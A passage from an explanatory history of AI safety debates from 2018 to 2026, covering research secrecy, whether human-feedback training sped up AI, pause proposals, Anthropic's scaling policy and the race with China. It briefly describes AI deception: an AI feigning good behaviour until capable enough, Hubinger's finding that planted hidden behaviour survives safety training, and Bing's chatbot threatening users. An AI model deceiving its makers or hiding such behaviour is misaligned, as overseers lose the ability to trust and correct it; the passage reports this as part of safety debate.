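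The risk added by haste, *x*, is the hardest to estimate. One way is to multiply the number of years by which Anthropic brings AI forward by the amount that an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk. If a year would reduce it by half a point, Anthropic would have to bring AI forward by six years to cancel out its 3 points. If a year would reduce it by six points, six months would be enough. Someone who expects safety research to make rapid progress just before dangerous AI arrives will therefore worry much more about small accelerations. An extra competitor can also raise the risk without changing when AI arrives, by making others less careful.

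Amodei told Fortune in July 2023 that there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would go wrong. His estimate can't show whether Anthropic raised or lowered that risk, because it is for a world that already includes Anthropic.

The calculation also leaves out the option of working to slow everyone down. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for eight years, makes this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks anyone who does has a duty to do everything they can "to change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary.

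### Keeping ideas private

MIRI, by contrast, had already restricted publication of its research. In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful optimiser at a goal. Soares didn't know whether the resulting insights would also help people build more capable AI. He thought some might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that a computer can guarantee how large its errors are. This makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing an alignment idea like that would do no harm. Other insights might be like probability theory,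 which can't sort pictures of cats on its own, but which researchers relied on to invent the machine learning that does. An alignment idea of that kind could lead to new capabilities five or ten years later, and nobody could tell beforehand which kind of idea they had.

The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Soares reported that they shied away from promising ideas when they didn't yet know whether the ideas were dangerous. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Privacy also saved them from having to explain half-finished ideas to outsiders, and Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's journals on electricity, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations.

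This policy made MIRI's work very hard to judge, since outsiders couldn't tell a breakthrough from a dead end. Soares admitted that he was describing his beliefs, not making an argument that should persuade everyone. He also said secrecy would matter least if existing methods were already close to producing general AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence capabilities. The scaling laws, published fourteen months later, made that situation look more likely. Labs then made rapid progress using more computing power and known methods, and they don't seem to have needed MIRI's theory. MIRI's secrecy probably prevented little acceleration, though no one could have been sure of that in 2018.

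Connor Leahy, a German-American programmer, tried both openness and secrecy within a few years. In 2019, as a student in Munich, he built a copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He still thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but he wanted researchers to get used to respecting one another's caution before anyone built something dangerous.

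A year later Leahy changed direction. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to reproduce GPT-3 and release it for free. They released a large collection of training text and then a series of models. The largest, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Leahy argued that this would help safety because companies and governments with enough money could copy GPT-3 anyway, while independent safety researchers could not afford to and needed a model whose inner workings they could study.

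In 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London. It soon published a policy on dangerous information, under which it classified each project by who could know about it and restricted the most sensitive work to named individuals. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he has since campaigned for governments to stop companies from building superintelligence.

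Leahy's move from open release to secrecy was a smaller change than it looks. EleutherAI copied what richer labs already had, while Conjecture withheld ideas that others might not have, so one person could support both policies. Conjecture also wanted to make a profit, and most start-ups keep their research secret for commercial reasons. Campaigning was a bigger change, because both earlier policies covered only what Leahy's own group released, and by 2023 he wanted rules that would bind everyone. EleutherAI's models still help safety researchers, but many people also learned to train large models from them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

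### Whether human feedback made ChatGPT possible

Researchers argued most fiercely about training models on human feedback, the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a helpful assistant. Paul Christiano had proposed the basic idea in 2015 as a step towards alignment. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing it with feedback from a computer program, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that human judgements would be more convincing. Colleagues then applied the method to language models. This work led to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and then to ChatGPT, which had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

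That month Christiano published a defence of his work, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have built the basic solution and watched it fail. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue before a human judge and must also learn from scarce, expensive human evaluations. Anthropic defended Christiano's method on similar grounds in *Core views on AI safety*, saying that Constitutional AI would have been impossible without it.

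Christiano had several answers to the charge that he had sped up AI:

- Human feedback was not yet very important commercially. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.
- Other people would have developed it anyway once it became profitable.
- Delay would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then spent money on it more suddenly, which he thought more dangerous than gradual growth.
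- Most useful safety work will happen when models are close to being dangerous, so time gained years earlier is worth less.

He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He wrote that this might put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished that anyone could say this so soon after ChatGPT. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, because no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version except Anthropic, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

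Christiano thought Habryka was giving the method credit for a good product launch. ChatGPT was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since 2020. He thought the public would have noticed eventually, and that the team that built ChatGPT would have found another way to make something just as good.

Part of their disagreement disappeared when they defined their terms. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of yearly investment in AI, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI and that rivalry between large companies would be hard to stop. These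 estimates are guesses, but both are short compared with the six years in the calculation above. They would alarm only someone who thinks a few weeks near the end could decide the outcome, or that extra competitors matter more than when powerful AI arrives.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that threatened and insulted some users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without this kind of human feedback. Habryka argued that, if so, companies needed the method to make a chatbot they could sell. Others replied that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without such training did not, so Microsoft might simply have trained it badly. The episode is too messy to settle the matter, but it fits another participant's suggestion that human feedback does less to improve good answers than to prevent terrible ones, which a company afraid of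 bad publicity would pay a lot to avoid.

Christiano also weakened his case by conceding that he had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, when they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop human feedback for commercial reasons. He also thought critics had a better argument against safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all. That argument applies more to GPT-3 and the scaling laws than to human feedback, so it applies to the people who founded Anthropic.

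## 2022 and 2023: Calls to slow down and pause, and the objections

Christiano and Habryka were arguing about whether safety researchers had accidentally sped up AI development. Until 2022, few people in the AI risk communities proposed slowing it down. Most thought a campaign to do so would fail, and some thought it would make things worse.

In a 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out how strange it was that AI safety researchers and AI companies were so friendly. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon worked on capabilities, Greenpeace worked on safety, and everybody went to the same parties. But he also listed reasons to leave AI companies alone. Pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the more careful American companies, so reckless or foreign developers would overtake them. Getting the whole world to agree to slow down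 looked extremely hard. And the safety researchers were friends with the people building AI and needed their goodwill to have any influence inside the labs.

### Yudkowsky loses hope in the technical plan

MIRI had hoped to work out how to align superintelligence before anyone built it. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky went further, writing on LessWrong that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with "slightly more dignity". The forecast was serious, although the title was an April Fools' joke. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from a third to a half, so work stays worthwhile even when success is very unlikely.

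He gave his technical reasons that June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Engineers usually learn by failing and trying again, but nobody would be left to try again if an AI killed everyone. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but he expected some problems to appear only in dangerous ones. For instance, an AI might start behaving well to deceive its makers only once it was intelligent enough to see that this would help it. He said he would settle for a powerful, useful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people, and that the field wasn't on course to achieve even that.

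Yudkowsky did not recommend a slowdown in either post. In April he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In June he argued that restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Nine months later he asked governments for something close to that worldwide stop.

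### Grace's case for trying

In December 2022, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, made the fullest early case for slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained that people who were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine thought it delusional to try to coordinate many humans. Her examples of slowing down included cutting general funding for AI, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting one kind of work until people had good reason to think it safe.

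Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed or given up, in answer to the many people who believed that somebody will build any technology that is possible and valuable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering have advanced much more slowly than they could have. Hardly anyone in any country tries to clone humans, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

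These cases refute the claim that economic value makes a technology unstoppable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because cloning a person or testing a vaccine gives a country no military advantage, and often a single regulator or a small profession could block the work. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and the main treaty against their spread came only after five countries had built them.

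Grace also thought a slowdown would not necessarily need something like a world government, as people assumed. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any treaty, because nobody gains by eating it. If AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading accurate information might achieve most of the slowdown. Where that failed, social disapproval might help, or countries might separately adopt similar laws.

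Nor did she accept that developers were in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If nothing else matters, both should build. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10 units. Her payoffs then imply two limits:

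- If the rival holds back, building earns 9 − 20*p* and holding back earns 0. Building pays only if *p* is below 45 percent.
- If the rival builds, joining in earns −1 − 10*p* and holding back earns −10. Building pays if *p* is below 90 percent.

When the risk of extinction is between 45 and 90 percent, each player should do whatever the other does, so both can safely hold back if they trust each other. But extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival. If it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower limit falls to about 8 percent. The upper limit stays at 90 percent because a second builder adds no danger in this model. Fear of extinction should therefore discourage people from starting a race much more than from joining one. This helps explain how lab leaders could take the danger seriously and still compete.

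Grace also tried a more complicated model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of each player's safety work also helps the other. The best response is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because making the rival's AI half as safe as it could be is better than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace didn't trust these models very far, and used them only to show that the case for racing isn't obvious.

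She accepted that even a huge effort might gain only a couple of years. But she thought those years could be valuable, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change fast, as they did when Covid arrived in February 2020. She tentatively favored trying to slow AI.

### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, while other AI research continued. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make advanced systems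 safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Business Insider reported 1,125 early signatories, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Stuart Russell also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

People could sign the letter for different reasons, since it raised fears about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, contacted the first hundred signatories to ask about their motives. According to *Wired*, relatively few were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many experts feared extinction, though they are good evidence of unease about the pace of AI.

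No lab announced a pause in the next six months. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download. Altman told the US Senate in May that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. So for a while OpenAI may have done roughly what the signatories asked, but for its own reasons and without letting anyone check. Musk had registered xAI two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it in July.

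Governments didn't impose a moratorium either, but in June Britain announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety, and in July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the letter, said in September that company leaders had privately told him they wanted to slow down but couldn't do it alone.

### Two refusals to sign

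Yudkowsky argued in TIME on March 29 that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the signatories were asking for far too little. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach its current capabilities, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half that long, so six months would make little difference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

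Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes that a coalition of states had announced beforehand, and that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He didn't expect any government to adopt the proposal, but he felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry often responded to the danger by saying that maybe nobody should build such an AI. MIRI later turned the idea into a draft treaty.

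Yudkowsky had changed his mind about whether a worldwide halt was worth asking for, but not about the need for one. In 2022 he had said that restraint would fail unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere, and in 2023 he listed what stopping them would take.

Demis Hassabis also refused to sign, because he thought a six-month moratorium wouldn't help at all. He said later that only the signatories would stop, when the whole world needed to, including China, and that nobody would be able to monitor it. He thought a long pause might be worse, because if chips kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, a teenager with a home computer might end up with the power of a data centre. He saw some hope that the leading developers could cooperate, since in 2023 there were only a few of them and they all knew each other. Altman and Amodei didn't sign either, and Amodei still says that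 a pause made little sense at the time.

Hassabis and Yudkowsky both noticed that the letter failed to address chips. Hassabis took this as a reason not to pause, while Yudkowsky took it as a reason to restrict chips as well.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton announced in May that he had left Google after a decade so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told The New York Times that he had expected AI smarter than people to be "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

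Hinton had assumed for decades that computer models would improve by becoming more like brains, but he now suspected that they had an advantage over brains, for two reasons. First, GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, although a large language model has at most about one trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. He told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 might therefore have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Second, digital copies of a model can each learn something different and share it immediately, as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it.

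The first observation is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its broad knowledge isn't evidence that it learned more from each page. The second observation describes a real advantage that people can't copy.

Bengio, who had signed the March letter, wrote in April that he probably wouldn't have done so a year earlier. He attributed the change to an "unexpected acceleration" and pointed to systems that could pass the Turing test by convincing people they were talking to a human. By August he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, though he had once expected it to take decades or centuries. Reading about safety had also led him to conclude that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He admitted it was painful to think his own work might have contributed to something very destructive.

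Neither had much to gain by saying this. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave his job, but both men were questioning the research that had made them famous. Each pointed to what the newest language models could do, which fits the timing of their statements. But they drew different conclusions about speed. Hinton hadn't signed the letter, because he thought China would carry on if Americans stopped.

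On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that both of them could sign. Its single sentence said that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed too, along with some 350 others. Hassabis would have liked a second sentence about AI's benefits, but he wanted credible people to contradict the view that there was no risk. The heads of three leading labs had now publicly accepted that their technology might cause human extinction, but had not promised to do anything differently.

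The same month, the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to make them safe. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. PauseAI set out to recruit the public, whereas earlier advocates of caution had mostly tried to persuade researchers and donors.

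### How an overhang eats into a pause

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a week-long debate on whether to campaign for a pause. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. One of her main concerns was an overhang, unused computing power that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once a pause ended. Most proposals covered training but not chips. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years since 2006, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, researchers would have little time to find and fix problems between generations of models.

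Suppose that without a pause, the computing power used in the largest training runs would double every six months, roughly the pace of those years. During a five-year pause, better chips would quadruple the computing power available for a training run, an increase that would normally take one year. Labs could make up that year almost immediately when the pause ended, so the pause would delay dangerous AI by four years instead of five.

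It would also replace some useful research time with time that may be less useful. Safety researchers would gain five years with the old models, but lose one year of gradual progress with newer ones. The two cancel out if a year with newer models is worth five times as much to them. Labs might also save money or improve their methods during the pause, and so catch up further when it ended:

| What continues during a five-year pause | Progress labs make up at once | Delay to dangerous AI | Pause gains nothing if a year with newer models is worth |
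|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even chip progress | None | 5 years | No amount is enough |
| Chip progress only | 1 year | 4 years | 5 times a year with old ones |
| Chip progress and some saving and better methods | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | Twice a year with old ones |
| Everything except the training itself | 5 years | None | The same as a year with old ones |

The calculation leaves out the danger that a sudden jump poses in itself, which Belrose thought accounted for almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Better chips alone wouldn't cause an unusually large jump, though. Ten years of improvements would give a 16-fold gain in computing power, and GPT-4 probably used dozens of times as much as GPT-3. But a lab that spent the pause building data centres could make a much bigger jump.

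Some participants suggested a limit on training that would rise every year, so that progress would restart gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage anything so careful. Freezing chip progress would remove the problem, but one commenter warned that a freeze of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and that the public wouldn't accept the cost.

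### What researchers could do with weaker models

Belrose also thought a pause would stall safety research by limiting it to models like GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already. She said the field had in effect gone through a pause before 2020, when it had no general-purpose models to study, and had produced mostly theory that turned out to be of little use. MIRI's own assessment of its research supports her on this point.

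Holden Karnofsky took the opposite view about GPT-4. That October, he wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount from current systems, and that it was hard to rule out catastrophic danger from slightly larger ones. He said that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once, perhaps for decades, and would also stop work on better chips and algorithms. He hadn't believed this a few years earlier, and cited the new models' capabilities as one reason he changed his mind. He supported a pause even though it went against his financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which he disclosed he had through his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei.

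Later research partly supports both positions. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training often failed to remove hidden bad behaviour they had planted in models no stronger than GPT-4, so researchers could still learn important things from weaker models. But researchers couldn't have used GPT-4 to study models that reason at length before answering, which labs began to release later that year.

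### Rivals, enforcement and how to end a pause

A pause in only some countries might let less careful developers take the lead. Belrose expected researchers who cared little about safety to work remotely for labs abroad, and other governments to try to overtake the countries that paused. Companies in those countries would look for loopholes, such as training models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

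Supporters of a pause mostly agreed that it had to be international. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), MIRI's Rob Bensinger supported an agreement between countries and international corporations. Others hoped a national pause could buy time to negotiate an international one. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap didn't mean a global agreement would follow. She also opposed a global pause even if it were possible, because she feared any authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

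Karnofsky thought the value of a partial pause depended on what kind it was. He thought a limit on training that the US Congress passed with broad public support would probably be good, even without foreign agreement or strict enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order, which the next president could cancel and which did not restrict chips or algorithms, would probably be bad. He had low confidence in both opinions.

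Belrose said that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted a moratorium, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader on LessWrong replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and that anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance has already met much of that burden. This is a fair argument for some government action, but it doesn't show that a pause would lower the risk.

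Evan Hubinger thought the campaigners' demand was too vague. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), he wrote that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask labs and governments to adopt that condition. He preferred responsible scaling policies, which tie further training to safeguards, and he had helped to draft Anthropic's. A few weeks earlier, another forum member had warned that if work on a pause starts only when tests show a model to be dangerous, it may finish too late. A pause requires laws, international agreements and the cooperation of thousands of people, and nobody knows how long those would take to arrange.

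### Whether campaigning would backfire

Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI speaking for himself, worried that campaigning would harm the AI safety movement. He hoped the movement would become the place where the best machine learning researchers came to understand the newest models, so that governments could draw on their expertise when the public demanded rules. He feared that it might instead block useful alignment research, much as parts of the environmental movement have often opposed nuclear power even though it could help with climate change. He had already seen some signs of this, such as people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt that doing so contributed to the problem.

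Ngo attributed the new interest in a pause partly to what he considered an unreasonable loss of hope in alignment research. Someone replied that people thought alignment was no harder than before but now expected powerful AI sooner, which made research less likely to finish in time and a pause more useful. This explanation fits Hinton, Bengio and Karnofsky better than Yudkowsky, who had also lost hope in the technical work.

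Others thought campaigners could avoid some of the hostility by choosing their words carefully. Clare (2023) pointed out in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* that people who block new housing rarely say they oppose it. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which is much harder to argue with. Grace had objected to the idea that asking for caution betrayed researchers at the labs. She wrote that many of those researchers also feared AI, and that none of them had a right to endanger everyone else.

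Three heads of AI labs signed the extinction statement two months after the letter, so the letter hadn't turned lab leaders against the safety movement, at least in public. The clearest backlash came from investors. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths a form of murder.

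## 2023 to mid-2026: Promises to stop under set conditions, and the case for staying ahead

In October 2023, Hubinger told pause campaigners to ask labs for clear stopping conditions. Anthropic (2023) had recently provided an example in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on September 19, in which it promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Christiano, Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had developed the general idea. Six days after Anthropic published the policy, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company, and in October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion.

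### How the promise worked

The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs:

- Level 1 models obviously can't cause a catastrophe. A chess program is one example.
- Level 2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but aren't reliable enough to help an attacker much. Anthropic put Claude 2 here.
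- Level 3 models would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can do about half of a set of tasks that test whether an AI could copy itself and keep running without human help.
- Anthropic left level 4 undefined, but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

Higher levels required stronger safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model's weights (its parameters), and that even a state would have to spend heavily to steal them. Before Anthropic could release one, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from the model and fail.

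Testing takes time, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test would be at two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

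Anthropic promised to pause training if a test indicated danger before the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic allowed one exception to its promise to pause: an extreme emergency in which, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In a footnote, the company wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

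Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise. The company designed the tests, ran them and judged the results, and its board could change the policy.

### OpenAI's board and its safety team

OpenAI adopted a similar framework in December 2023. It already had a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive and a safety team that had been promised a share of the company's computing power. These were also protections against moving too fast, but both failed within a year.

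On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of them, Sutskever, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors gave the public no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

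OpenAI's board probably didn't dismiss Altman to slow AI down. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board hadn't removed him over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust. But trust mattered for safety too, because the directors relied on Altman for information. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said in 2024 that he had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes.

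The crisis showed that the board's legal power was of little use if the staff and the main investor could move the work elsewhere. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. In 2019 OpenAI had limited its directors' financial stakes so that they could put the mission first, but it hadn't limited its employees' stakes.

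The safety team, called Superalignment, lasted ten months. OpenAI announced it in July 2023, with Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company bought more chips, falling to 5 percent if total computing power had grown fourfold.

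Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that it never received its 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike moved to Anthropic.

Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when it got close to general AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped its threat to take away the shares after the press reported it. His willingness to lose so much makes his stated reason for leaving unusually credible.

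Sutskever gave no such reason, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe general AI. In June he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within three months. That October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit company within two years.

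### The argument for a lead over China

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment until OpenAI fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information, which he disputed. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about 165 pages long. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added another threefold gain, for a combined increase of almost tenfold a year, or nearly 10,000-fold in four years. He thought this made it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less.

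Aschenbrenner argued that whoever built superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage, and that China could win by building more power plants and data centres or by stealing American models. He thought the labs' security was so poor that they were in effect handing their results to the Chinese government. He wanted them to lock down their research, and he expected the US government to take over the work by 2027 or 2028.

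He also presented the lead as a safety measure. If America were two years ahead when AI began to improve itself, he argued, it could stop for six months to solve an alignment problem and still win, but with a lead of only two months it would have to rush through the most dangerous period. Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports this point, because in it the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

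Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in being believed. When the essays came out, he was starting an investment firm to bet on rapid AI progress, and by the following year it managed more than $1.5 billion. The forecast also made it easier to raise money for the enormous data centres he described, whether or not governments took his advice on security.

Amodei made a similar argument in several essays, but put more emphasis on slowing China down. His argument starts from a belief he formed before founding Anthropic, that AI's risks, as he now puts it, "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead by developing AI quickly and denying rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for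 their support.

This plan faced a test in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model cost about $6 million, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that an Anthropic model trained nine to twelve months earlier had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Since the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, he thought DeepSeek was roughly on trend. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, which China couldn't get if the controls held.

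In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), Amodei explained how the controls would help safety. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model, and he hoped that by 2027 it could reliably detect most problems, including a model's attempts to deceive people. But he feared that powerful AI would arrive first. If democracies had a clear lead, he wrote, they might "spend" part of it on finishing this research. He repeated the idea in "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) and called stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable.

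Commercial interest doesn't fully explain Amodei's support for export controls. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they also cost the chipmaker Nvidia sales, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, he criticised chip sales to China even more harshly, comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

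Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assume that whoever is ahead will use the lead for safety. To do so, the leader has to know how far ahead it is, recognise the danger in time and be willing to give up some of its advantage. By then, it may be making a lot of money from its newest models, and people who believe that being first brings lasting military dominance will want to extend the lead instead.

A country's lead also differs from a company's lead. Suppose the best American company is eighteen months ahead of China but only one month ahead of the next American company. If it pauses alone, it can pause for one month before it loses first place. To use the other seventeen months, the American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. Export controls do neither. So the case for using export controls to gain time depends on a second policy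 for using that time, which Amodei mostly left out until his call to slow down in September 2026.

Max Tegmark made a more basic objection in October 2024, arguing that a coalition couldn't win by building superintelligence first because nobody knew how to control it, so racing for it would be suicidal for every side. Amodei's plan depends on solving alignment in the time a lead would provide. If solving alignment would take decades, as Yudkowsky expected, an eighteen-month lead would make little difference.

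### Anthropic stops promising to stop alone

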